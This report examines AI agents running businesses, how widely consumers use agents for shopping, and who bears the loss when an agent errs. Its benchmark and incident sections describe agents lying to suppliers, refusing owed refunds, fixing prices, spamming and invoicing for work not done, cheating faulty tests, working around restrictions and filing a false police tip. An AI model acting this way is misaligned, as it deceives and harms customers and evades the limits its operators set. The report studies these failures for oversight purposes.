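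Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes a more successful shop run by Claudius, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The shop expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic changed the models, instructions and tools during the same period, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Anthropic considers procedures among the most important changes. Claudius had to research cost and delivery time before quoting a price, which led to higher prices and longer but more realistic waits. It could also see what it had paid for each item and collect payment from customers before placing an order. It still had no way to pay suppliers, so it had to ask a person to make each purchase.

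Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash that set sales targets. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved roughly eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic noted that both agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses. Those shared weaknesses are a reason to be cautious about replacing a human approval step with a second copy of the agent.

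Some mistakes could have broken the law. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for a later date, which a 1958 US law bans. Claudius also offered an employee a security guard job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Other employees noticed the problem in both cases. *Wall Street Journal* reporters testing a similar machine talked it into giving away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

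Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the models to be helpful. Claudius acted like a friend who wants to be nice, which is a bad way to run a shop when customers are trying to get things for free.

### A simulated year of business

Later models have bargained much harder in Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulation of a vending machine business. In *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and has a year to make as much money as possible. It finds suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles complaints. The agent is told it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance", and nobody approves its decisions.

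Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares the earnings and conduct of recent models. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the correct figure was in the text available to the model, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made up a false one on purpose.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
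| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price-fixing agreements in all six games against rivals |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected price fixing |

In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00. The supplier matched the invented price, so it received 35 cents less per can than the agent was really paying.

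Customers lost out too. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, promised refunds that it didn't pay, according to TechFeed. In its year-end notes, it listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies, according to the unofficial site Claude World. Opus 5 made no such false promises but ignored complaints that deserved refunds.

GPT-6 Astra's record shows that an agent can do well without lying, at least in this simulation, but honesty doesn't guarantee good results. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports no deception by Claude Opus 4.8, which sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did. In one run it lost over $9,000 to a "membership". Opus 4.8 also negotiated badly and left its machine mostly empty, so its low earnings don't show that honesty reduced its profit.

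### Fixing prices and cheating on the agreement

In the Arena version of Vending-Bench, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another. In July 2026, Andon Labs tested Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 this way. In *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, Сизов (2026) reports that Sol persuaded its rivals to agree on a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks the agents were buying for $1.50. Sol then charged $2.14 and took so many customers that Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight.

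Opus told Sol that it wouldn't report the trick. When Opus later matched the lower price, Sol complained to "management" and asked for a penalty. The agents could email management, but they always got a noncommittal reply and nobody ever intervened.

TechFeed, citing TechCrunch, reported 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3. These numbers are a poor measure of harm, because a price-fixing agreement harms customers, who pay less when it collapses. Real price fixing is illegal in many countries, and a shop owner might not know that an agent had arranged it.

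In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 fixed prices in nine of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with four of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collusion, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. In one run, Fable 5 called price fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered presenting it as "market stabilization". An instruction that only reminds such a model of the law may not be enough to prevent collusion.

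### Businesses with real money

Agents running real businesses have earned much less than those running simulated ones. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300, an unlocked computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. The agents sent 2,797 spam emails. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and contacted them in bulk. After email providers blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too many messages, it sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately.

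The instruction was extreme, and few sensible owners would give it to an agent with no limits. But the recipients of the spam and invoices were real, so some of the evidence of misconduct comes from outside simulations. When email was blocked, the Qwen agent moved to a payment tool that could reach the same sort of people.

Andon Labs set tighter rules in a test published on 5 December 2026. The rules banned unsolicited messages to potential customers and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. All 15 businesses lost money. Claude's businesses made 11 of the 12 sales (Andon Labs, *Make Me a Million-Bench*). GPT-6.2 Astra made no sales but came first, with an average loss of $89, because it spent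 little.

Seventy-seven hours is too short to judge most new businesses, but the result suggests that a high score in a simulated market, where customers reliably turn up at the machine, is weak evidence that an agent can find its own customers.

In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) simulated agent-run firms, many of which went bankrupt. They found that pressure to recover losses could change which tools the agents used, and that agents often chose harmful ones. The researchers had provided the harmful tools, so the experiment doesn't show how often an ordinary shop's agent would find them.

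### When one agent copies another

A company may use a team of agents that share their work, and bad conduct can spread among them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments, with methods and predictions fixed in advance. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. It could submit honest work and fail, report the fault, or break the instructions by cheating to pass the test.

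Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone in the first experiment. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' work, with each piece labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The label seems to have worked partly by giving the agents permission to cheat. Among agents with no example to copy, 30 of 68 cheated when the instructions said that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, compared with four of 68 when the instructions left that sentence out. The example also mattered, because it showed the agents how to cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats also cheated.

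Warnings worked best when they came early. When an unlabelled record included one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 with one warning from an honest agent and to 2 with two warnings. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread of cheating depended heavily on the task.

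The bicycle shop could face a similar problem if several agents wrote its ads and learned from a shared file of earlier ones. If one agent called a water-resistant jacket waterproof and the platform's automatic review accepted the ad, the other agents would see a false claim that had apparently been approved. Vaid's results give the owner a reason to check claims before an ad is listed in the file as accepted. Deleting a bad ad from the file might work better than labelling it as rejected, though Vaid didn't test this.

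The 94% figure comes from programming tasks in which honest work always failed Vaid's test. An honest ad can still sell a jacket, so the share of selling or posting agents that would copy a lie may be different. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments. The total of 20,111 agents counts some agents again in each round, and about 80% of it came from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

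### Unintended actions on real websites

Agents can also act wrongly without a commercial goal or a bad example. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

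In one case that July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police system marked it as spam, according to press reports. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable". As with the blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, the agent's work reached outsiders before anyone responsible for the agent had checked it.

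This case is mainly relevant to the audit trail, because even a company that develops AI models and studies their failures took two months to deal with a false statement by one of its own agents. An agent that publishes ten posts a day would publish about 600 in that time. The case isn't evidence that a profit goal makes agents lie.

Checking actions as they happen could shorten the delay. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors its test environments for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A false product claim would be harder to detect this way, because an ad that contains a lie can look much like any other ad.

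### Newer models and clearer instructions

Some newer models behave better. Opus 5 took part in price fixing in every Arena game, while Opus 5.5 considered it about 30 times and rejected it each time. But progress hasn't been steady. Fable 5 colluded more than Opus 4.8, and GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. A business can't assume that a newer model will be more honest, so it would be sensible to test again on its own work when it switches models.

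Different tests of the same model can also give different results. TechFeed noted that Anthropic had rated Opus 5 as its least deceptive recent model five days before Andon Labs published the results on broken agreements. Both findings could be accurate, since a model may behave well in a standard safety test and badly in a year of competition.

The simulations may exaggerate the problem if models treat them as games. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) cautions that the results don't prove Opus 5 would do the same in a live business. According to TechFeed, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs replies that nobody has established that models can reliably tell a test from real work. A model that mistakes real work for a test could deny a real customer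 a refund.

It is also hard to tell how much of the misconduct in Vending-Bench comes from the goal, because every model gets the same instruction to maximise its balance. A better test would run the same model many times, telling it in half the runs to make as much profit as possible and in the other half to make a reasonable profit and treat customers fairly.

The evidence on whether instructions help is mixed. El and Zou told their models to stay faithful to the facts, and Vaid banned cheating, yet many agents disobeyed. In Project Vend, by contrast, requiring Claudius to research a price before quoting it made its quotes more realistic. For the bicycle shop, requiring the agent to check each claim in an ad against the manufacturer's specifications may work better than telling it to be honest, particularly if separate software blocks the ad until the agent has done so.

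## How much these agents are used, and for what

Millions of people have set up consumer agents since September 2026 but don't yet seem to buy much through them. From Black Friday to Cyber Monday in 2026, the payments company Stripe counted $20 million in orders placed by AI agents. Over the same period in 2025, it processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds.

People often confuse four measures of how popular these agents are: how many people say in surveys that they are interested, how many accounts exist, how many purchases people complete after using AI (AI-assisted purchases), and how many orders the agents place (agent-completed purchases). Someone might say in a survey that an AI shopper sounds useful, set up Muse, ask it to compare kettles and then buy one on Amazon's website. That person counts towards the first three totals but not towards agent-completed purchases.

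Even the fourth total doesn't measure how much agents do without a person checking. Muse asks before it buys, and dots do too when they use ChatGPT Wallet, so a person probably approved most of the orders agents have placed so far.

### Surveys and accounts

In September 2024, nearly 70% of US adults weren't interested in AI shopping assistants, according to an EMARKETER and CivicScience survey cited in EMARKETER's *Comet Trends & Statistics*. OpenAI released its first browser agent four months later, so most respondents were judging something they had never used. Some may have pictured a chatbot that recommends products. The other 30% is about 80 million people, which leaves plenty of room for growth.

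A survey about today's agents would need more specific questions. Someone might let an agent reorder printer ink but not book a holiday, and their answer may depend on whether the agent asks before it pays.

The best-known figure for the number of accounts comes from Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). On 21 October, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse over a month and a half. About 25% of them, or roughly 2.5 million people, used it on any given day.

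Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, wrote that a quarter of adopters use it daily. The 25% could be the same people every day, but it could also be that all adopters use Muse about one day in four. Osmonbekov also placed Zuckerberg's comparison with Threads, Meta's rival to X, right after the number of accounts, but Zuckerberg made it just after talking about how often people use Muse and keep using it. He said Muse was at more than twice the level at which Threads started, which can't refer to accounts because Threads had 100 million sign-ups within a week of its launch.

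A few weeks after the launch, more than 3 million people a week gave Muse at least one prompt, and more than 4 million used it in some way, according to internal data in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. The million or so who used it without giving a prompt may have been reading the results of tasks they had set up earlier. These weekly figures are lower than Meta's total of 10 million accounts, but they predate it, so dividing them by that total would understate the share of people who kept using Muse.

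Shopping was the most common use. Meta said that more than a quarter of people using Muse used it for shopping, with an average purchase of over $200. It didn't say how many had completed a purchase, so the share may include people who only asked about a price. A few expensive orders could also have raised the average. For example, nine purchases of $100 and one flight for $1,100 average $200.

### Purchases that people complete themselves

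AI-assisted purchases are probably far more common than agent-completed ones, but harder to count. PYMNTS's *Amazon Wins 59% of AI-Assisted Purchases as Checkout Becomes the Prize* (2026) gives Amazon's share. Amazon has tried to keep outside agents such as Muse off its site, so those agents can't have placed many of these orders. It seems more likely that people ask an AI for advice and then buy on Amazon themselves, though Amazon's own AI tools may account for some of the 59%.

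The 59% is a share of an unknown total, so it doesn't show how large AI-assisted shopping is. The category is also very broad. One person might spend an hour discussing vacuum cleaners with a chatbot, while another glances at an AI summary above search results, and a researcher could reasonably count both purchases or only the first.

Researchers can measure AI-assisted purchases by asking shoppers whether they used AI, but people forget. Shops can count visitors who arrive through a chatbot's link, but this misses anyone who closes the chat and types in the shop's address. Neither method measures whether people would let an agent place the order. OpenAI's retreat from Instant Checkout moved ChatGPT back towards AI-assisted shopping, in which people place the order themselves.

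### What Stripe counted

The *New York Times* published Stripe's $20 million figure on 1 December, according to *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). That is about 5 cents for every $100 of the $40 billion from a year earlier. The true share for 2026 is lower if Stripe's total payments grew during the year, as they probably did.

Stripe is also only one processor, so its count may not include agents that pay on websites using a different one. It might miss an agent that pays with a card saved in its user's account, because the payment can look like any other. The share of all online shopping that agents complete could therefore be higher or lower than 5 cents per $100.

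FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026) summarises further details that Stripe published on 8 December. Spending through agents peaked at 115 times its level on 1 September, a pace of more than $1 billion a year. The multiple is so large mainly because spending started so low. The figures imply that agents were spending only tens of thousands of dollars a day through Stripe at the beginning of September, a week before Meta launched Muse. Spending had reached about 80 times the September level by mid-November, and it rose about 44% from then to the peak.

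On Black Friday, agents spent 95% more than on the previous Friday. Orders rose by 71% and users by 49%, so the average user placed about 15% more orders and spent about 14% more on each. But people buy more on Black Friday with or without an agent. To show that shoppers were switching to agents, Stripe would have to compare these increases with those for its other payments.

What people bought changed too. In early and mid-November, travel and accommodation made up more than 40% of spending through agents. Retail's share reached 63% on Black Friday and was about half over the following three days. These are shares of money spent rather than of orders, so one family's flights could count for more than dozens of toys.

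People disagree about whether $20 million is a poor result. Brian Stempeck, a co-founder of Evertune, which tracks how AI models portray brands, called the growth "definitely disappointing". Bryan MacDonald, a marketing director, doubted that shopping was a problem that needed solving. Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, replied that this was "a three-month-old technology" and that consumers seemed to be coming back, according to Landymore.

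Limited availability supports Tedeschi's view. Over that weekend, only Pro subscribers in the United States could use OpenAI's wallet, and Amazon was blocking Muse during the busiest shopping days of the year. There is also some evidence of repeat use, since 41% of the people who bought through agents over the holiday weekend were first-time users and the other 59% had done it before. But Stripe would need to follow September's buyers to show how many of them returned.

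However, limited access isn't the whole explanation. Muse was free and had more than 10 million accounts by October, so the weekend's orders come to less than $2 per account, even if they all came from Muse. MacDonald's argument may apply to clothes and presents, which many people enjoy choosing, but it seems weaker for flights. Travel's large share before the sales suggests that people may be keener to delegate purchases that involve a lot of tedious comparison.

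Stripe's figures also help with the question Meta left open. If a quarter of Muse's 10 million users had each bought one thing for $200 by 21 October, they would have spent $500 million in 43 days. Even at the $5 million a day that Stripe's agent orders averaged over the Black Friday weekend, 43 days of orders would total only $215 million. Either most of the people who "shopped" with Muse hadn't bought anything through it, or the quarter was a share of a smaller group of active users, or much of the money bypassed Stripe. The last explanation seems the least likely, because Muse's main way to pay is Stripe's wallet, Link.

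### What people asked Perplexity's agent to do

Usage logs are better evidence of what people want from an agent because they contain the actual requests. The most detailed log study of a general consumer agent is *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025), which covers Perplexity's browser, Comet, from its launch on 9 July 2025 to 22 October. Yang works at Harvard and the other five authors work at Perplexity.

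A request counted as an agent request only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in a connected app, such as an email account, so an ordinary web search didn't count. Software sorted all the agent requests from 100,000 randomly chosen users by topic and task.

Comet's users differed from typical shoppers. People in digital technology made about 30% of the agent requests, and students made another 16%. People in marketing and sales were 7% of users but made over 10% of the requests. The earliest group to get access made nine times as many requests per person as those who joined once Comet was open to everyone. Use was much higher in richer countries.

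Shopping accounted for 10% of requests, behind productivity (36%), learning (21%) and media (16%). Learning's share may be unusually high because Perplexity promoted Comet on campuses at the start of the academic year. Some of the shopping may have been for work, since it made up 25% of requests from people in advanced manufacturing but only 5% of those from students.

Most people who used the agent for shopping wanted help choosing. A request can include several tasks, and of the requests about goods, 72% involved searching for products, 58% involved summarising information about them, and 20% asked the agent to put something in the cart. Yang and colleagues list every task that appears in more than 5% of requests in its category, and buying goods isn't on the list.

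| Type of request | Share of all agent requests | Share of these that asked the agent to buy or book |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | 8.9% | Under 5% |
| Services | 1.0% | 20% |
| Flights and other transport | 2.7% | 9.5% |
| Lodging | 1.8% | 5.5% |
| Restaurants | 0.4% | 25% |

Together, requests to buy or book in these categories made up at most about 1.1% of everything people asked the agent to do. The study classified what people asked for rather than what the agent finished, so approval steps don't explain the low share, and people probably completed fewer purchases than they requested. Comet had no approval steps once it started a task, so some of these purchases may have gone through without a further check.

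Small percentages like these are uncertain. When Yang and colleagues tested their classifier on 1,000 requests with known labels, it chose the right task 81% of the time. Mislabelling even a few of the very common searches as purchases, or purchases as searches, would change the measured share of purchases a lot, but such errors are unlikely to hide a large amount of buying.

The data are also more than a year old. Perplexity released a better agent the day after the study period ended, and Muse and ChatGPT Wallet have since made it easier for an agent to pay. No comparable log study of either seems to be public. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examined 177,000 tools that agents can use, which shows what agents could do but not how often people ask them to do it. It also found little evidence on which websites and systems agents work in.

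### How often people keep a check in place

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best data on how closely people supervise an agent, though most of it concerns programming. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can set it to approve every action automatically. New users did this in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%.

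Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but part of the increase may simply result from approving fewer actions, since a user who approves every action can refuse a bad one and has less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks.

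Watching an agent and interrupting it works better for coding than for shopping. A programmer can usually test a change and reverse it, but an order takes a single click, and the shop may have charged the card before the user notices a mistake.

Anthropic also studied nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude labelled the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper limit and at least a quarter of the actions had no person involved. Software engineering made up nearly half of the actions, and e-commerce no more than a few per cent.

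These percentages count individual actions, so they can't be converted into a share of purchases. A programming job with 300 edits counts 300 times, while a purchase might take 20 actions, only one of which spends money. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether an action was real. For example, some or all of the cryptocurrency trades that one group of agents made with little human direction may have been simulated.

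Later data suggest checks on each action have become weaker. By August 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission requests, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

To test whether people read the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a programming study and changed the text of one request in each session to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

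The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a reason to want this result, because it was replacing manual approval with the automatic check. Still, the difference is very large. Users do look more closely at some questions. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of permission requests.

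In October 2026, Anthropic announced that the automatic check would become the default in most Claude apps for Pro, Max and Team subscribers. Software rather than a person will now review many of the actions in those apps, including actions that don't involve programming.

Other recent research is also mostly about technical work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) uses logs from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Anthropic has analysed about 400,000 more Claude Code sessions. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said that how closely they watched an agent depended on the risk, the complexity of the task, their trust in the agent and how rushed they were. Several didn't always read the reasoning it displayed.

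Shoppers may not relax their checks in the same way. Someone who buys one thing a week through an agent would need more than 14 years to reach 750 purchases. But people who get used to automatic approval at work might want it for their shopping too.

### Advertising and posting

The advertising figures involve far more money than the shopping figures, but they don't measure what AI agents bought. In October 2025, Zuckerberg attributed $60 billion a year to Meta's automated ad products. That was about 30% of the company's advertising revenue at the time, and ordinary bidding software did much of the buying.

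The chief executive of Magnite, which sells the technology, expects outside agents to account for at most $700 million in 2027, only about 1% of Meta's $60 billion.

These numbers are less reliable than Stripe's because each platform holds the data on its own ads and decides what to call automated. If Meta counts only campaigns with full Advantage+ status, an advertiser who excludes one placement could remove a campaign from the total, even though software still made almost every decision. Platforms also can't easily recognise an outside agent that connects the same way as software that ad agencies have used for years.

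Even less is known about posting. In Yang and colleagues' data, 2.3% of agent requests involved creating a social media post or message, compared with 1.8% that involved putting goods in a cart. Among people in marketing and sales, 8.1% of requests involved creating a post or message. But a request to create a post might produce only a draft, which the user edits or throws away. The logs also exclude all accounts that run on other software, such as OpenClaw.

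Counting accounts doesn't measure how much these agents are used, as Moltbook's registrations showed, and websites can't rely on agents to identify themselves. Staufer and colleagues report that Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because Comet didn't identify itself as an agent. They also cite the internet company Cloudflare, which documented Perplexity crawlers disguised with generic signatures to get around blocks.

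Software that detects automated accounts can badly misjudge how many there are even when it classifies most accounts correctly. Suppose a network has a million accounts, 1% of them automated, and a detector catches 90% of the automated accounts but wrongly flags 2% of the human ones. It will flag 9,000 automated accounts and 19,800 human ones, for a total almost three times the true number of automated accounts. Researchers could correct for this if they knew the detector's error rates, but measuring those would require a sample of accounts whose operators had been identified for certain. The rates could also change if operators changed how their accounts behave.

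### The measures compared

| Measure | Source | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 70% of US adults not interested, September 2024 | EMARKETER and CivicScience | Opinions about AI shopping assistants | Anything people did, and every agent released since |
| More than 10 million Muse users, October 2026 | Meta | People who had set up an agent | Whether they kept using it or bought anything |
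| More than 3 million people prompting Muse each week, autumn 2026 | The Information | People who gave it at least one prompt | What they asked for, and later growth |
| Amazon's 59% of AI-assisted purchases, October 2026 | PYMNTS | One retailer's share | The total, and whether an agent placed any of the orders |
| $20 million in agent orders, Black Friday to Cyber Monday 2026 | Stripe, via Landymore | Orders by agents that Stripe could identify | Other processors, and how many orders a person approved |
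| 10% of agent requests about shopping, 2025 | Yang and colleagues | What Comet's early users asked for | Completed purchases, and newer agents |
| Automatic approval in 20% to over 40% of sessions, published in February 2026 | Anthropic | How Claude Code users set their permissions | Shopping, ads and posts |
| A person involved in up to 73% of actions, published in February 2026 | Anthropic | Single actions by agents built on Claude | Whole tasks, and agents built on other models |
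| $60 billion a year through automated ad products, October 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg | Revenue from products that Meta calls automated | How much a person decided, and other platforms |
| Up to $700 million in ad spending through outside agents in 2027 | Magnite's chief executive | One executive's forecast | Actual spending |
| 2.3% of agent requests about creating posts or messages, 2025 | Yang and colleagues | Requests to Comet | Whether anything appeared online, and accounts run by other software |

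## Who bears the loss when an agent errs

In the United States, users will probably pay for most of their agents' misunderstandings, unless the shop takes the goods back. They have better protection if a criminal steals from them. But in November 2026, several large banks adopted terms that treat an agent's actions as the customer's own, and Citi's terms do the same for the actions of anyone who obtains a login leaked from the agent. Federal law probably overrides that part of Citi's terms, though no court seems to have tested it.

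Dots and Muse ask before they buy, so their users will find it hard to argue that they never agreed to a purchase. Who bears the loss is hardest to settle when an agent spends under standing authorisation or holds the user's banking password.

### How a loss moves from one party to another

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a two-person tent for at most $300, and the agent orders one from an online shop with the user's credit card. The user then disputes the charge with the bank that issued the card. If the dispute succeeds, the bank refunds the user and takes the money back from the shop through a card network such as Visa or Mastercard, a process called a chargeback. The network's rules determine which complaints qualify and what evidence the shop can offer in its defence.

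A shop that loses a payment dispute can end up paying for somebody else's mistake. If the shop wins, the user or the bank bears the loss, depending mainly on whether the user authorised the payment. The company that developed the agent normally has no part in the dispute unless it was also the seller.

### The agent misunderstood

In the mildest case, the agent follows all its instructions and buys a two-person tent for $280, but the tent weighs six kilograms and the user wanted to carry it up a mountain.

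The user probably can't get out of a purchase on the grounds that software made it. Most states, though not New York, have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade group for retail banks, notes that under this law two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. The term covers programs that act without a person reviewing each action. The Act's official comments compare such software to a tool and say that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. The Act's drafters foresaw that AI might one day act autonomously and left the courts to adapt the definition.

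The Act does let an individual cancel a transaction if they made an error while dealing with another party's automated system and the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must also report the error promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. This may not help with the tent, because most checkouts let the buyer review and correct the order before paying. It is also unclear whether an error by the user's agent counts as an error by the user.

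The Consumer Bankers Association also asks whether a business meets its legal duty to inform consumers if only the agent receives the information. An agent might read the small print more carefully than its user would, but the user could still be bound by a condition that no person had seen.

A card dispute is unlikely to succeed either. Regulation Z, the federal rule for credit cards, lets cardholders dispute a charge for goods that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, but this shop delivered the tent it had advertised. The user has to rely on the shop's returns policy and may have to pay the return postage.

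Shoppers in the European Union and the UK can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, although they may have to pay to send the goods back. US federal law has no equivalent for ordinary online orders. A right to cancel is useful when an agent misunderstands its user, because nobody has to work out whether the user gave poor instructions or the agent misread them. Some purchases are exempt, including hotel bookings for particular dates, so a user whose agent books the wrong weekend could have to bear the loss.

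### The agent exceeded its limits

Suppose the agent pays $480 for a tent, despite the $300 limit, without asking first. With ChatGPT Wallet, the user would have seen the total and had to approve it.

Regulation Z caps a credit card user's liability for unauthorised use at $50, but the cap doesn't apply if the buyer had "actual, implied, or apparent authority" to use the card. Suppose a user tells an agent in a private chat to spend no more than $300, and it spends $480. The agent had no actual authority to spend that much, but it may have had apparent authority if the user's conduct gave the shop good reason to think it could. The Consumer Bankers Association considers it unclear, at best, how this test applies to AI agents. A signed mandate could help the user, since a shop that has received a $300 limit can't reasonably believe that the agent may spend $480.

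The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, cover payments from a bank account or with a debit card. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that interprets both, says in its *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* that a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. But if the consumer gave that person the card or login, the transfer doesn't count as unauthorised until the consumer has told the bank to stop accepting transfers by that person.

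The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* (2016) applies this to a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority the consumer gave them, and makes the consumer fully liable. By analogy, a user who gave an agent a bank login would have to pay the whole $480. Users who stop trusting an agent should tell the bank, because switching the agent off in its own app may not count as notice.

The analogy may not hold. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. A bank could reply that the user gave the login to the company that runs the agent. That argument is weaker when OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, because there may be no company that received the login. The bank might then argue that the user made the transfer with a tool, and the user would answer that the agent had no actual authority to exceed the payment limit.

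| | Bank account or debit card | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| Federal rule | Regulation E | Regulation Z |
| Limit on the user's loss from unauthorised use | $50 or $500, depending on how quickly the user reports it, with no fixed limit after long delays | $50 |
| Someone the user gave access to spends too much | The user pays, until the bank has been told to stop | The user pays if the spender had actual, implied or apparent authority |
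| Goods never arrive | Not an error that Regulation E covers, though a debit card network's rules may help | The user can dispute the charge |
| Who must prove that the payment was authorised | The bank | The card issuer |

The major card networks go beyond these rules by promising cardholders zero liability for unauthorised transactions and offering extra chargeback rights. However, the zero-liability promise also depends on what counts as "unauthorised", so a user who let the agent pay could face the same argument about authority.

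An agent might also choose a way to pay that has none of these protections. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for low fees could use new payment systems, including ones based on stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a steady value. The association's members earn fees from card payments, so they have a reason to emphasise the dangers of alternatives. But a user could indeed save a dollar in fees and lose the right to dispute a $300 payment.

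### Someone deceived the agent

A dishonest third party can cause the loss in several ways, and the differences affect who pays.

The simplest case is a fake shop that takes $300 and never sends a tent. The payment probably counts as authorised because the agent had the user's permission to make it, even though the shop was lying. If the agent paid by credit card, the user can still dispute the charge because nothing arrived. The card network tries to recover the money through the bank that handles the fake shop's payments, and that bank may bear the loss if the shop has disappeared. If the agent paid by bank transfer, the user has much less protection, since Regulation E doesn't treat a failure to deliver as a bank error.

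A criminal might instead steal the user's bank login from the agent, or from the company that runs it, and make the transfer directly. The CFPB's FAQs describe a very similar case, in which a consumer shares account details with a business such as a lender and a hacker steals them from the business's computers. The CFPB treats the hacker's transfer as unauthorised. It also rules out making consumers bear more of the loss because they were careless.

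The eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* limits a customer's loss to $50 if they report the theft of a login or card within two business days of learning about it. A customer who reports later can bear up to $500. For example, a customer learns of a theft on Monday but doesn't tell the bank until Saturday, and the thief takes $300 on Tuesday and $200 on Friday. The customer bears $50 of Tuesday's loss. If the bank can show that a prompt report would have prevented Friday's loss, the customer also bears that $200, for a total of $250. If the thief had taken $2,000 on Friday and the bank could show the same, the customer would have borne $500 in total.

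If customers don't report a theft within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it, they can be liable for later transfers that a report would have stopped, with no fixed limit. If an agent moves money often, a customer can easily miss a stolen $90 on a statement with forty legitimate payments.

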